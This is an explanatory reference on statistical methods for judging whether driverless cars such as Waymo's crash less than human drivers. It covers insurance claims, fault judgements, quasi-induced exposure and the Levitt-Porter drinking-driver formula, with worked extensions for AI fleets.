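Waymo does not publish fault figures because, it says, fault is a legal determination. It points instead to insurance claims. When a driver injures someone or damages their property, the victim can claim against the driver's liability insurance. The insurer pays if that driver was responsible, so a paid claim is a rough sign of fault.

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims, which Waymo published. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. An earlier comparison over 3.8 million miles found 76 per cent fewer property damage claims and no injury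 claims.

The claims study shows that Waymo has to pay for harm much less often than human drivers do, but it doesn't measure the share of Waymo's own collisions for which Waymo was responsible. In its announcement, Waymo (2024) nevertheless called the reduction in claims "robust evidence" that it had no responsibility in the vast majority of its collisions. If human drivers generated 100 claims over some distance and a driverless fleet generated 12 from only 15 collisions, the fleet would have far fewer claims but would still be responsible for most of its collisions.

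In the braking example, an involvement rate counts the crash against the driverless car, just as it would if the car had been waiting at a red light. An at-fault rate leaves the crash out if the car broke no rule. In a claims study, the result depends on whether the injured passenger claims against the car's operator, the driver with the phone, or both. A payment by the operator's insurer may count as one claim whether it covers a tenth of the damages or all of them. Claims studies also miss victims who never ask for money.

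Involvement rates have one advantage over the other two, which is that they fall when a car avoids other people's mistakes. A car that swerves out of the way of a drunk driver is in one fewer crash, but its at-fault rate stays the same.

Teoh and colleagues did not calculate an at-fault rate, but their figures allow a rough one. Ten crashes in 50 million miles is 0.2 per million. If every human crash had one at-fault driver, the national average of 1.8 vehicles per crash would imply a human at-fault rate of about 2.3 per million. Waymo's rate would be about a tenth of that, a bigger reduction than for overall crash involvement. But this estimate ignores shared fault and relies on judgements the researchers made from Waymo's own accounts.

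### Reading the crashes one by one

A journalist at the newsletter Understanding AI instead read the crash reports individually. The resulting article, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), covers 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag opened. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, something hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12, someone ran into a moving Waymo. Two crashes did not involve contact with the Waymo. In the remaining four, fault seemed mixed or unclear.

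One of the four resembles the braking example. A dog ran into a road in Phoenix, the Waymo braked and changed lanes, and another vehicle hit it from behind. In another, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. The company said the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, more than a human could have managed, but it is unclear whether the car should already have been going more slowly.

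The count of four is probably too low, because it depends on sorting most crashes by who hit whom. The journalist also found a couple of rear-end crashes that may have followed needless braking. In one, the Waymo had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

The most dramatic case was one of the two without contact with the Waymo. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it safely. A fifth collided with a pickup truck while trying, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of the truck's passengers complained of back pain.

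Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes like this because it covers only surface streets and excludes any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo. The second exclusion is reasonable, since police data on human drivers also leave out untouched vehicles, but it will make driverless cars look safer than they are by comparison if they cause more of these crashes than people do.

An earlier Understanding AI review, *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, looked at 45 crashes from the previous six months. It judged other drivers mostly or wholly at fault in 37 of the 41 that involved a driving mistake. A fault rule for drivers can miss crashes like the four that involved no driving mistake. In one, a wheel came off the Waymo, and in the other three a passenger opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter.

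Neither review has a comparison group, so they can't show whether Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do. Crash rates and case reviews are more convincing together, because a counting error is unlikely to explain the record of a fleet that has fewer crashes per mile and also seldom hits anyone.

### Who writes the reports

The insurance institute's researchers and the journalist both relied on the companies' own accounts of their crashes. Jang tested how much the wording matters by having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the narratives and identify which vehicle had struck the other. Jang instructed it to consider only the physical contact and ignore fault, and compared its answers with a separate field in the federal form that records where the damage was. That field marked the automated car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, and the model's answer matched in only 7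 of them.

Some of that may be the model's error, and human readers may be harder to sway. But the mistakes favoured the companies, lowering the share of crashes in which the automated car was the striking vehicle from 10.7 to 4.1 per cent. Judgements about the primary contributor depend even more on how someone describes the crash, so they could also err in the companies' favour.

Narratives also omit details. Jang's model classified 18 per cent of crashes with an open airbag as ones where nobody would have called the police, because the narrative never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by taking airbag data from the coded field. They could not do the same for the severity of the damage, which companies often describe only as "minor".

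### Cars with nobody in them

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos in the insurance institute's study were empty. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of those involving occupied cars. So part of the reduction in injuries comes from having fewer people in the cars.

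Jang estimated how much empty cars contribute to the gap in injuries among the more serious crashes. Someone was hurt in 66 per cent of the crashes of human-driven cars and 28 per cent of the driverless ones. When the driverless car had someone in it, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. This estimate is approximate because trips with passengers may differ in route and time of day.

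Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag opens have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction in injury crashes. Carrying fewer people who could be hurt is also a benefit, unless the empty trips add much traffic.

### An average driver or a careful one

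All these human rates include crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so they are the right comparison for predicting what happens if driverless cars replace the drivers now on the road. They can't show whether the cars drive as well as a careful person, a standard that a victim may reasonably expect.

If careful drivers covered 90 per cent of all miles and had 2.5 crashes per million, and everyone else had 18, the average would be 4.05, almost exactly the human rate in the insurance institute's study. Waymo's rate of 1.28 would be about a third of that average but half the rate of careful drivers. Nobody can do this calculation with real figures because the number of miles people drive while sober and attentive is unknown. Waymo does compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but only in simulated crashes, where mileage doesn't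 matter.

### Miles from one company

These results apply only to Waymo. Cruise, which General Motors owned, had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation before it stopped in October 2023. The insurance institute's researchers judged the Cruise car a possible or definite primary contributor in 9 of them, but without mileage figures they could not tell whether 41 was a high number. Tesla discloses even less, and Understanding AI found that it redacts the narratives in its federal reports. In China, Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data to compare with that mileage.

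Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every operator to report its monthly mileage, broken down by place and by whether a human was supervising. Until it does, researchers comparing the other companies have to estimate exposure from the crashes themselves, as Jang does for rear-end collisions.

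## Exposure inferred from drivers who were not at fault

When nobody knows how far a group of drivers has travelled, researchers can estimate the group's share of driving from crash records. A driver who runs a red light does not choose which car to hit. If 15 per cent of the cars hit by such drivers have young drivers, then young people probably do about 15 per cent of the driving at those times and places. This method, called quasi-induced exposure, treats the not-at-fault drivers in two-vehicle crashes as a random sample of traffic.

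### Origins in the 1960s

Lighthizer (1989), in *An Empirical Validation of Quasi-induced Exposure*, traces the idea to a 1964 paper by Thorpe, whose method needed no record of fault. Thorpe assumed that the drivers who cause collisions resemble the drivers who crash alone. Suppose men make up 73 per cent of drivers in single-vehicle crashes and 76 per cent of drivers in two-vehicle crashes. On Thorpe's assumption, 73 per cent of the at-fault drivers in the two-vehicle crashes are men. Men must then make up 79 per cent of the other drivers for the two figures to average 76, and Thorpe took this second figure as men's share of traffic.

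Carr tested the assumption in 1969 on about 101,000 crash records from Ontario and found it did not hold. Carr's own method relied on the investigating officer's judgment of who was responsible and used the other driver to measure exposure. Hall used a similar method that year but relied on police summonses to identify the responsible driver. Both found that young and old drivers caused more than their share of crashes. The "quasi" in the name distinguishes this approach from Thorpe's, because estimating exposure now requires a record of fault as well as a count of crashes.

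The method is cheap, and it can break exposure down by anything recorded on the crash form. In Lighthizer's data for Michigan's interstates in 1986, men were 66 per cent of the not-at-fault drivers by day and 72 per cent at night. *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina* used the method to measure unlicensed driving, which teenagers may not report accurately in a survey. Only 1.2 per cent of the not-at-fault 16-year-olds and 1.7 per cent of the 17-year-olds had never held a licence, so unlicensed driving appeared to be much rarer than self-reports had suggested.

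### Two assumptions and a ratio

The method assumes that each crash has one at-fault driver and one not-at-fault driver, and that the researcher can tell which is which. It also assumes that the not-at-fault drivers are a random sample of everyone driving at that time and place. The researcher then calculates an involvement ratio for each group:

**Involvement ratio = group's share of at-fault drivers ÷ group's share of not-at-fault drivers**

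A ratio above 1 means the group causes more crashes than its share of traffic would predict. Suppose young drivers are the at-fault driver in 30 of 100 crashes and the not-at-fault driver in 15. Their involvement ratio is 30 per cent divided by 15 per cent, or 2. For everyone else it is 70 divided by 85, or 0.82. Dividing 2 by 0.82 gives 2.4, so young drivers cause 2.4 times as many crashes as other drivers for the same amount of driving. This figure is the same as the unadjusted odds ratio in a responsibility study.

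Lighthizer gives a real example from largely rural stretches of Interstate 94 in Michigan:

| At-fault vehicle | Hit a car | Hit a pickup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 893 | 78 | 971 |
| Pickup | 105 | 11 | 116 |
| Total | 998 | 89 | 1,087 |

Car drivers caused over eight times as many of these crashes as pickup drivers, but there were far more cars on the road. The involvement ratio is 116 ÷ 89 = 1.30 for pickups and 971 ÷ 998 = 0.97 for cars. Pickup drivers therefore caused about a third more crashes for the same amount of driving, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly no difference to 80 per cent more. The ratios are less precise in smaller samples. In Lighthizer's random simulation of 500 crashes among five groups with identical risks, they ranged from 0.82 to 1.13.

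Any bias in the rule for assigning fault also biases the ratio. *Statistical implications of using moving violations to determine crash responsibility* found that relying on citations can distort the exposure estimate too. Shared fault is also a problem. Lighthizer cites a 1985 analysis which concluded that both drivers contributed to about 40 per cent of two-car crashes that killed a driver.

### Testing the random-sample assumption

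The crash table alone is enough to test whether at-fault drivers hit other vehicles at random. If they do, at-fault car drivers and pickup drivers should hit pickups in the same percentage of their crashes. In the table above, the figures are 8.0 and 9.5 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce. *Statistical methods to support induced exposure analyses of traffic accident data* applies the standard test for whether the rows and columns of such a table are independent.

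Lighthizer ran the same comparison for men and women. On local roads in Michigan in 1986, 59.8 per cent of the drivers hit by men were men, compared with 57.4 per cent of those hit by women. Lighthizer took results like this as support for the method. But with almost 119,000 crashes, chance would hardly ever produce a gap of 2.4 points, so the drivers who were hit were close to a random sample but not exactly one.

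Most later tests compare two-vehicle crashes with larger ones. In a pile-up, a collision between two vehicles often draws in a third, so researchers assume that the third driver is even closer to a random pick from the traffic. *Validation of quasi-induced exposure representativeness assumption among young drivers* (2016) compared 41,323 not-at-fault drivers aged 17 to 20 in two-vehicle crashes in New Jersey with 6,464 in larger ones. It found no statistically significant difference in age, sex or type of vehicle. In the North Carolina data, 48 per cent of the not-at-fault teenagers were male in both two-vehicle and three-vehicle crashes, but 15 per cent were Black in two-vehicle crashes and 12 per cent in three-vehicle crashes.

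Jiang (2005), in *An Investigation of the Underlying Assumptions of Quasi-Induced Exposure*, compared not-at-fault drivers in two-vehicle crashes with those in crashes involving more vehicles. In California, men made up 64.1 per cent of both groups, but vehicles other than cars and pickups made up 7.8 per cent of the not-at-fault vehicles in two-vehicle crashes and 4.8 per cent in larger ones. Jiang considered gaps of this size too small to matter in practice, although the difference in vehicle types was statistically significant. Yet using 4.8 instead of 7.8 per cent to measure exposure would raise these vehicles' involvement ratio by about 60 per cent. It is also unclear which figure is better, because larger crashes happen in different circumstances. In Michigan in 2001, 60 per cent of them were straight rear-end collisions, compared with 30 per cent of two-vehicle crashes.

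Roadside observations provide a check on exposure estimates drawn from crash records. Lighthizer counted drivers and vehicles along Interstate 94 and found "reasonably good qualitative agreement" with the crash data, though the statistical tests did not always confirm it. *Validating the representativeness assumption of the quasi-induced exposure method* (2021) compared not-at-fault drivers with a US national survey in which observers recorded passing drivers. The two groups did not differ significantly in sex or vehicle type, and their ages were "marginally similar". *Validation of not-at-fault driver representativeness assumption for quasi-induced exposure* (2019) reported a similar result for fatal crashes, using the later not-at-fault drivers in crashes of three or more vehicles.

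Defenders of the method conclude from such results that it is credible, and the New Jersey study recommends that researchers run their own check each time they use it. But all these tests are limited to traits that a police form or a roadside observer can record, which do not include skill at avoiding other people's mistakes. If attentive drivers escape half the collisions that would otherwise have involved them, they may be underrepresented among the not-at-fault drivers in small and large crashes alike, in which case comparing the two kinds of crash would not reveal the bias.

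### A sample that changes with the mistake

The Michigan study *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions* sorted 114,666 two-vehicle crashes from 2014 by what the at-fault driver had done. If not-at-fault drivers were a random sample of the state's traffic, their mix should have been the same whatever the mistake. Its counts give these shares for five of the actions:

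| At-fault driver's action | Men among not-at-fault drivers | Over 60 | In a heavy vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving too fast | 62% | 14% | 12.3% |
| Failing to yield | 52% | 15% | 4.1% |
| Ignoring a signal or sign | 52% | 19% | 4.3% |
| Backing improperly | 51% | 17% | 3.6% |
| Failing to stop in time | 50% | 15% | 3.9% |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance, and they affect the results. Heavy vehicles had an involvement ratio of 0.26 for crashes caused by speeding, which suggests that their drivers cause few of them. If the exposure figure came from the crashes in which someone failed to stop in time, the ratio for the same at-fault drivers would be about 0.82.

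The study suggests that heavy vehicles spend much of their time on freeways and similar roads, where speeding is common. If so, the not-at-fault drivers may be a fair sample of the traffic where each kind of mistake happens, but not of traffic in general. The figure of 0.26 would then be right for the roads where speeding crashes occur. The study had no mileage data or traffic counts to check this. It concludes that exposure estimates will be biased if crash records leave out some kinds of hazardous action.

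A French team, Lenguerrand, Martin and colleagues (2008), raised a different objection in *Limits of the quasi-induced exposure method*. They compared the method with a standard case-control design, which compares people who have an outcome, here responsibility for a fatal crash, with people who don't. The data covered 10,748 drivers who had compulsory alcohol and cannabis tests between 2001 and 2003. The team found with both methods that alcohol and cannabis raised the risk of causing a fatal crash, but concluded that the methods "are not equivalent".

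The methods differed mainly in which drivers they used. Quasi-induced exposure compares the two drivers within each two-vehicle crash and needs a separate control group for drivers who crashed alone. The case-control design includes drivers from every type of crash, however responsibility was divided. Lenguerrand and colleagues considered it the better way to measure how much a driver characteristic matters to road safety as a whole. Both designs take their controls from drivers who crashed without being responsible, so even perfect agreement between them would not have shown that those drivers represent ordinary traffic.

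The evidence favours the method's defenders for large groups such as men and women, whose share of traffic the method seems to estimate to within a few percentage points. An error of that size can completely change the answer for a small group.

### Crashes that automatic braking cannot affect

Some safety equipment affects only certain kinds of crash, which allows a version of the method that needs no judgement of fault. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something ahead, but it should not affect how often other drivers hit that car from behind at a red light. The number of those rear impacts can therefore stand in for miles driven. The Michigan study lists automatic braking among the measures that quasi-induced exposure can evaluate, and cites a 2022 analysis of pedestrian crashes.

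Suppose cars with the system hit the vehicle ahead 30 times, and other drivers hit them from behind 50 times. For cars without the system, the figures are 240 and 200. The ratio of frontal crashes to rear impacts is 0.6 with the system and 1.2 without it, so the system appears to halve the risk of hitting the vehicle ahead. This estimate doesn't require knowing how many cars had the system or how far they were driven.

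The accuracy of the result depends on the choice of comparison crash. If sudden automatic braking caused 10 of the 50 rear impacts, only 40 of them reflect the amount of driving. The corrected figure is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75, and the reduction in risk is 38 per cent instead of 50. A researcher could avoid most of this error by counting only impacts on cars that had already been stationary for some time.

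### The method applied to driverless cars

Waymo's cars offer a direct test, because their mileage is known and the answer from quasi-induced exposure can be compared with the answer from miles. The calculation below uses the counts of two-vehicle rear-end crashes from Teoh and colleagues and treats the striking driver as at fault, which is only roughly true:

| | Striking | Struck |
|---|---|---|
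| Waymo | 2 | 13 |
| Human drivers | 96,452 | 96,452 |
| Waymo's share | 2 ÷ 96,454 | 13 ÷ 96,465 |

Dividing the first share by the second gives an involvement ratio of 0.15, compared with 0.09 when the ratio is based on miles. Both are far below 1, but the crash-based estimate of how likely Waymo's cars are to hit the vehicle ahead is about 1.7 times the mileage-based estimate.

The gap arises because other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars at 0.60 times the rate per mile for human-driven cars. At the human rate of 0.43 per million miles, 13 rear impacts would correspond to about 30 million miles of driving, but Waymo's cars had driven 50 million. The method therefore divided the two striking crashes by too few miles and overstated their rate.

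All these estimates are very uncertain. In the involvement ratio, the two human counts are equal, so they cancel out and leave 2 ÷ 13. The 96,452 human crashes add almost nothing to the ratio's precision, which is limited by the small number of Waymo crashes (15). Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.68, compared with 0.02 to 0.37 for the mileage-based ratio. One more crash with a Waymo as the striking vehicle would have raised the involvement ratio from 0.15 to 0.23.

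Even the gap between the two methods may be due to chance. Both methods count the same two crashes in which a Waymo car struck another vehicle, so the gap depends entirely on how often other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind. That rate may be no lower than the rate for human-driven cars.

### What the error depends on

The Waymo result is a case of a general rule. Let *a* be the number of crashes that a group causes per mile, and *h* the number per mile in which it is the not-at-fault party. Over *M* miles the group has *aM* at-fault crashes and *hM* not-at-fault ones. Dividing one by the other removes the miles and leaves *a* ÷ *h*. For two groups, the comparison is:

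**Estimated relative risk = (*a*₁ ÷ *a*₂) ÷ (*h*₁ ÷ *h*₂)**

The true relative risk of causing a crash is *a*₁ ÷ *a*₂. The estimate is therefore correct only if other people's mistakes lead to collisions with both groups equally often per mile. Otherwise, it is off by a factor equal to the ratio between the groups' values of *h*. For Waymo, 0.09 ÷ 0.60 gives the 0.15 found above.

A group can lower its *h* by avoiding other people's mistakes. A fleet that avoids 40 per cent of the not-at-fault collisions that human drivers would have had will seem to cause crashes 1.67 times as often as it really does. Defensive driving counts against the fleet because the method infers how much it drives from the collisions it was in but did not cause.

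Provoking mistakes has the opposite effect. When the driverless car in the braking example stops for a plastic bag and is hit from behind, a rule that blames the rear driver clears the car of fault, and the crash then counts as evidence that the car was driving more. If needless braking had caused ten more rear impacts on Waymo's cars, the struck count would have been 23 and the involvement ratio would have fallen from 0.15 to 0.09, as though the fleet had become safer. Avoidance and provocation can also cancel out. A car that is good at avoiding collisions but often brakes for no reason may have the same *h* as a human driver, so a normal rate of rear impacts does not show that its braking is normal.

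The same problem affects comparisons between human drivers. Lighthizer discusses an older theory of "proneness", which holds that some people are more likely than others to be in crashes, whether or not they are at fault. Drinkers may be an example, since alcohol could slow their reactions to someone else's error. Drummer and colleagues found an odds ratio of 6.0 for alcohol in Australia. If drinkers were 20 per cent more likely than sober drivers to be the not-at-fault party over the same distance, the true relative risk would be 7.2.

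A difference in *h* can also come from the roads. Lighthizer reports an argument from 1973 that induced exposure measures the chance of meeting another vehicle, not distance. A car meets more vehicles per mile in heavy traffic than on an empty road. If Waymo's routes gave other drivers unusually few chances to hit its cars from behind, 0.15 would be the fairer estimate because, unlike the mileage, it accounts for that. This seems unlikely for a fleet that drove on city streets, but the crash counts alone cannot rule it out.

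The method is most tempting where mileage is missing, as it is for Cruise. Cruise's cars were definite or possible primary contributors in 9 of their 41 driverless crashes, and Waymo's in 10 of their 64. These figures include a few single-vehicle crashes. Using the remaining 32 and 54 crashes as the measure of exposure gives 9 ÷ 32 = 0.28 for Cruise and 10 ÷ 54 = 0.19 for Waymo, so Cruise's cars appear to have caused crashes 1.5 times as often. The confidence interval for that ratio, about 0.6 to 4.1, is too wide to say which company's cars were safer.

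Data on more crashes would narrow that interval but would not remove the bias. If Cruise's cars braked needlessly more often than Waymo's, the extra crashes would have made Cruise look better than it was. If exposure included only the crashes in which the company's car was stationary (13 for Cruise and 28 for Waymo), the ratio would rise from 1.5 to about 1.9. But a car that stops unexpectedly can provoke those crashes too.

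## Relative risk inferred from which types of driver collide

Quasi-induced exposure doesn't need mileage data, but it does need a judgment about which driver was at fault. *How Dangerous Are Drinking Drivers?* (Levitt and Porter, 2001) presents a method that needs neither. It compares drinking drivers with sober ones using only the numbers of fatal two-car crashes that involved two drinking drivers, one, or none.

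The usual way to learn how many drivers have been drinking is to stop cars at random and ask for a breath test. *Decomposing the Danger of Drinking Drivers* (Dunn and Tefft, 2014) points out that the drunkest drivers are the least likely to agree. Crash records avoid that problem, but the number of drinkers in crashes could be high because drinkers are dangerous or because there are many of them. Collisions between two drinkers help to separate these explanations. If drinkers are rare, they seldom meet each other, so if they often crash into sober drivers but seldom into each other, they are probably few and dangerous.

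### Five assumptions and a formula

The method assumes that:

- there are two types of driver, here drinking and sober
- the types mix equally, so a driver's type affects neither how many other cars the driver meets nor which type they are
- one driver's error causes the crash
- the types of driver in one crash do not affect the types in another
- drinking drivers are at least as likely as sober ones to cause a fatal crash.

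Let *d* be the drinkers' share of traffic and *s* the sober drivers' share. If a sober driver's chance of causing a crash when two cars meet is 1 unit, a drinker's is θ units, where θ is the relative risk. Either driver's error is enough for a crash, and the chance that both make a fatal error at the same meeting is small enough to ignore, so the two drivers' chances can be added.

| Drivers who meet | Share of meetings | Chance of a crash | Crashes, in proportion |
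|---|---|---|---|
| Two drinking | *d*² | 2θ | 2θ*d*² |
| One of each | 2*ds* | θ + 1 | 2*ds*(θ + 1) |
| Two sober | *s*² | 2 | 2*s*² |

Now square the number of mixed crashes and divide by the product of the other two numbers. The result, *R*, has 4*d*²*s*² on both the top and the bottom, so the traffic shares cancel:

**R = (mixed crashes)² ÷ (drinking-drinking × sober-sober) = (θ + 1)² ÷ θ**

If drinkers are four times as likely as sober drivers to cause a crash, *R* is 25 ÷ 4 = 6.25. A researcher works backwards from crash counts to θ. Suppose 100 fatal crashes consist of 10 between two drinkers, 50 between a drinker and a sober driver, and 40 between two sober drivers. Then *R* is 50² ÷ (10 × 40) = 6.25, and solving the equation for θ gives 4 or ¼. Drinkers are assumed to be at least as dangerous as sober drivers, so θ is 4. The researcher can then use θ and the same counts to calculate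 the share of drivers on the road who have been drinking, which here is a fifth.

When the two types are equally dangerous, *R* is 4, the lowest value that any θ gives. A smaller *R* means that chance has distorted the counts or that an assumption is wrong.

### The estimates and the attempt to replicate them

Levitt and Porter estimated that drivers with alcohol in their blood were seven times as likely as sober drivers to cause a fatal crash, and legally drunk drivers 13 times as likely. They used data on American crashes from 1983 to 1993, when the legal limit in most states was 0.10 per cent.

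The estimate depends heavily on how finely the researcher divides the data. Dunn and Tefft counted 48,047 fatal two-car crashes at night in the same period. Both drivers were legally drunk in 7.5 per cent of them, one was in 48.4 per cent, and neither was in 44.1 per cent. Applying the formula to these pooled figures gives an *R* of 7.1 and a θ of only 4.9. Both values are too low because the calculation treats a drunk driver in Texas at 2 a.m. as equally likely to meet any driver in the country at any hour of the night. Drunk drivers cluster at certain times and places, so they meet each other more often than this assumption implies, which lowers *R* and therefore θ.

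Levitt and Porter reduced this error by assuming equal mixing only within narrower groups of crashes. For drivers with any alcohol, their estimate of relative risk was 5.14 when they grouped crashes by year, hour and whether it was a weekend, and 7.51 when they also grouped them by state. Drinking drivers must still cluster somewhat within a state, for example around bars at closing time, so even the higher figure may be too low.

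*How dangerous are drinking drivers now?* (Dunn and Tefft, 2016), a preview of their results, reported that they could not replicate Levitt and Porter's work by following the published description. Levitt and Porter had selected their crashes differently from the way they described, though this made no meaningful difference to the results. *Replicating the Levitt and Porter estimates of drunk driving* (Dunn and Tefft, 2020) identified the causes of the failure and gave guidance for using the method. Dunn and Tefft thought the difficulty of replication partly explained why other researchers had largely ignored the method.

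How alcohol is measured makes a bigger difference. Many drivers in fatal crashes never had a blood test, so Levitt and Porter based their estimate of 13 only on states and years with nearly complete testing, which removed almost 80 per cent of their sample. In their preliminary 2014 paper, Dunn and Tefft instead used the government's statistical estimates of the missing alcohol levels. After a rough adjustment for the coarser grouping of their data, they put the risk for drunk drivers at about 9.7 times that of sober drivers from 1988 to 1993. Dunn and Tefft suspected that the states with thorough testing were not typical of the country. Drunk drivers are very dangerous by either figure, but the gap between 9.7 and 13 gives a fair idea of how much the estimate depends on the data.

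The method also allows comparisons over time. Without that adjustment, Dunn and Tefft's estimate for drunk drivers rose from 5.81 in 1983–87 to 7.58 in 2008–12. *The Excess Mortality Risk and Prevalence of Drinking-and-Driving in the United States* (Tefft and Dunn, 2020) found that the excess risk of drinking drivers then fell sharply in the five years to 2017. Such estimates are useful partly because the future of the main alternative, the national roadside survey, is in doubt. The US House of Representatives voted in 2015 to bar federal funding for it.

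### Replacing drinkers with AI

The same formula could compare AI-driven cars with human drivers. θ would now be an AI car's chance of causing a crash divided by a human driver's. This would be useful when companies do not publish their mileage, but the assumptions are harder to defend.

Having only two types of driver is a minor problem. AI cars differ by company and software version, but θ still compares the average AI car with the average human driver. It would not, however, show whether one company's cars were much worse than another's.

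The assumption of equal mixing fails when AI cars drive only in certain districts. Suppose that half the cars in a city centre are AI cars, each a quarter as likely as a human driver to cause a crash. Of 100 two-car crashes there, 10 would involve two AI cars, 50 would be mixed and 40 would involve two human drivers, so *R* is 6.25. If a researcher adds 60 crashes from suburbs that have no AI cars, the human-human count rises to 100 and *R* falls to 2.5. No value of θ gives an *R* that low.

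Real fleets are nowhere near evenly mixed with traffic. Waymo's driverless cars drove about one mile in every 4,400 in the insurance institute's study. If they had mixed evenly with other traffic and been as dangerous as human drivers, the expected number of crashes between two of them would have been about 0.02. Yet Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between Cruise cars in April and May 2023 alone. A report published by NHTSA (2025) describes two driverless Waymos leaving neighbouring spaces in a Phoenix car park, where one drove forward into the other, which was reversing. Landymore's *Bumper to Bumper* describes two that collided on a dead-end street in San Francisco, with a third stuck behind them. These incidents are not strictly comparable with the 0.02, which covers only crashes on public roads that people would report to the police, but they show AI cars meeting each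 other where the fleet gathers.

Differences in reporting can also distort *R*. Human drivers report only about half of their crashes, while companies, as IIHS points out, have strong business reasons to report every crash that qualifies. If half of the human-human crashes in the city centre went unreported, their number would fall from 40 to 20 and *R* would double to 12.5. The AI cars would then appear about a tenth as dangerous as human drivers instead of a quarter. Levitt and Porter avoided this problem by using fatal crashes, which the federal government records in full, but the driverless cars in the IIHS study had no fatal crashes. Counting only injury crashes would not fully solve the problem either, because two empty cars can collide with no one inside to be hurt.

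AI cars also share software, so one bad update could cause a run of similar crashes. The counts would then contain less information than the same number of independent crashes. Even without such runs, the estimate of *R* is imprecise while crashes between AI cars are rare. With only ten such crashes, chance alone could put *R* off by nearly a factor of two in either direction, however many other crashes the data include.

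### Two answers to one equation

Replacing θ with 1/θ leaves *R* unchanged, so the formula cannot be used to determine which type of driver is more dangerous. This hardly matters for alcohol, because plenty of other evidence shows that drinking makes driving worse. But a researcher studying AI cars is trying to find out whether they or human drivers are more dangerous.

The city centre's 10, 50 and 40 crashes fit equally well whether AI cars are half the traffic and a quarter as dangerous as human drivers, or a fifth of the traffic and four times as dangerous. Even a rough traffic count would distinguish a half from a fifth, but needing one makes the method less appealing. When θ is close to 1, the two answers imply almost the same share of AI cars in traffic, so a rough count can't distinguish them.

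### When a crash needs both drivers

The most serious problem is the assumption that one driver's error causes the crash, because it excludes interaction harm. In the braking example, the crash requires both the AI's mistake and the human's inattention. If AI cars brake for things that human drivers ignore, and other AI cars nearly always stop in time behind them, most of the resulting crashes will add to the mixed count. The formula will count them as evidence of how dangerous each type is by itself.

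The following extension is an original derivation for this reference and is not part of Levitt and Porter's model. Let *g* be the extra chance of a crash when an AI car meets a human driver, beyond what their separate errors would produce. As before, the unit is a human driver's own chance of causing a crash. The chance of a crash at a mixed meeting becomes 1 + θ + *g*, while the chances for two AI cars or two human drivers stay the same. So:

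**R = (1 + θ + g)² ÷ θ**

With θ = 4 and *g* = 1, *R* is 36 ÷ 4 = 9. For that *R*, the original formula, which has no *g*, gives a θ of about 6.9, so AI cars would look nearly seven times as dangerous as human drivers when their own errors make them only four times as dangerous.

A researcher who sees only the crashes cannot correct this, because one equation now has two unknowns. Suppose there are 10 crashes between AI cars, 60 mixed crashes and 40 between human drivers, which makes *R* equal to 9. All of these combinations fit the counts exactly:

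| Relative risk of AI cars (θ) | Interaction (*g*) | AI cars' share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 6.9 | 0 | 16% |
| 9 | −1 | 14% |

AI cars could be much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers, and interactions between the two could add crashes or prevent them. Observing more crashes in the same proportions would not resolve this uncertainty.

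### What mileage adds

Each row of that table implies a different share of traffic, so independent mileage data can pick out the right one. Let *k* be human drivers' mileage divided by AI cars' mileage. If the other assumptions hold and each mile brings the same number of meetings, then:

**θ = (AI-AI crashes ÷ human-human crashes) × k²**

**g = (mixed crashes ÷ human-human crashes) × k − 1 − θ**

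If AI cars drive a fifth of the miles, *k* is 4. That gives θ = (10 ÷ 40) × 16 = 4 and *g* = (60 ÷ 40) × 4 − 1 − 4 = 1. Without the interaction, there would have been 50 mixed crashes instead of 60.

The mileage has to be accurate, because the formula for θ squares it. Putting the AI cars' share at 18 per cent instead of 20 would change θ to 5.2 and *g* to 0.6. Clustering adds AI-AI crashes and removes mixed ones, which would make θ too high and *g* too low, so the estimate could miss real interaction harm.

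Too few AI cars have collided with each other to estimate θ this way, but Waymo's mileage still puts a limit on *g*. While AI cars are rare, nearly every car they meet has a human driver, so their rate of two-vehicle crashes should be (1 + θ + *g*) ÷ 2 times the human rate. Teoh and colleagues found 1.02 such crashes per million miles for driverless Waymos and 2.82 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.36 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.48). If *g* were zero, the ratio could not fall below 0.5, even for a car that never made a mistake, because human drivers would still run into it.

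The observed ratio makes θ + *g* equal to −0.28, with an interval from −0.44 to −0.04. Since θ cannot be negative, *g* must be −0.28 or lower on the central estimate. Part of this negative value may come from slower roads or from the researchers' judgements about which crashes people would report. But we would also expect a negative *g* if Waymo's cars avoid some of the crashes that other drivers' mistakes would otherwise cause, a possibility the original model excludes.

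Avoidance also affects crashes between two AI cars. If AI cars fail to avoid other drivers' errors only a fraction *v* as often as human drivers do, *R* becomes (θ + *v*)² ÷ (θ*v*), and the formula gives θ ÷ *v* instead of θ. Quasi-induced exposure has the same bias.

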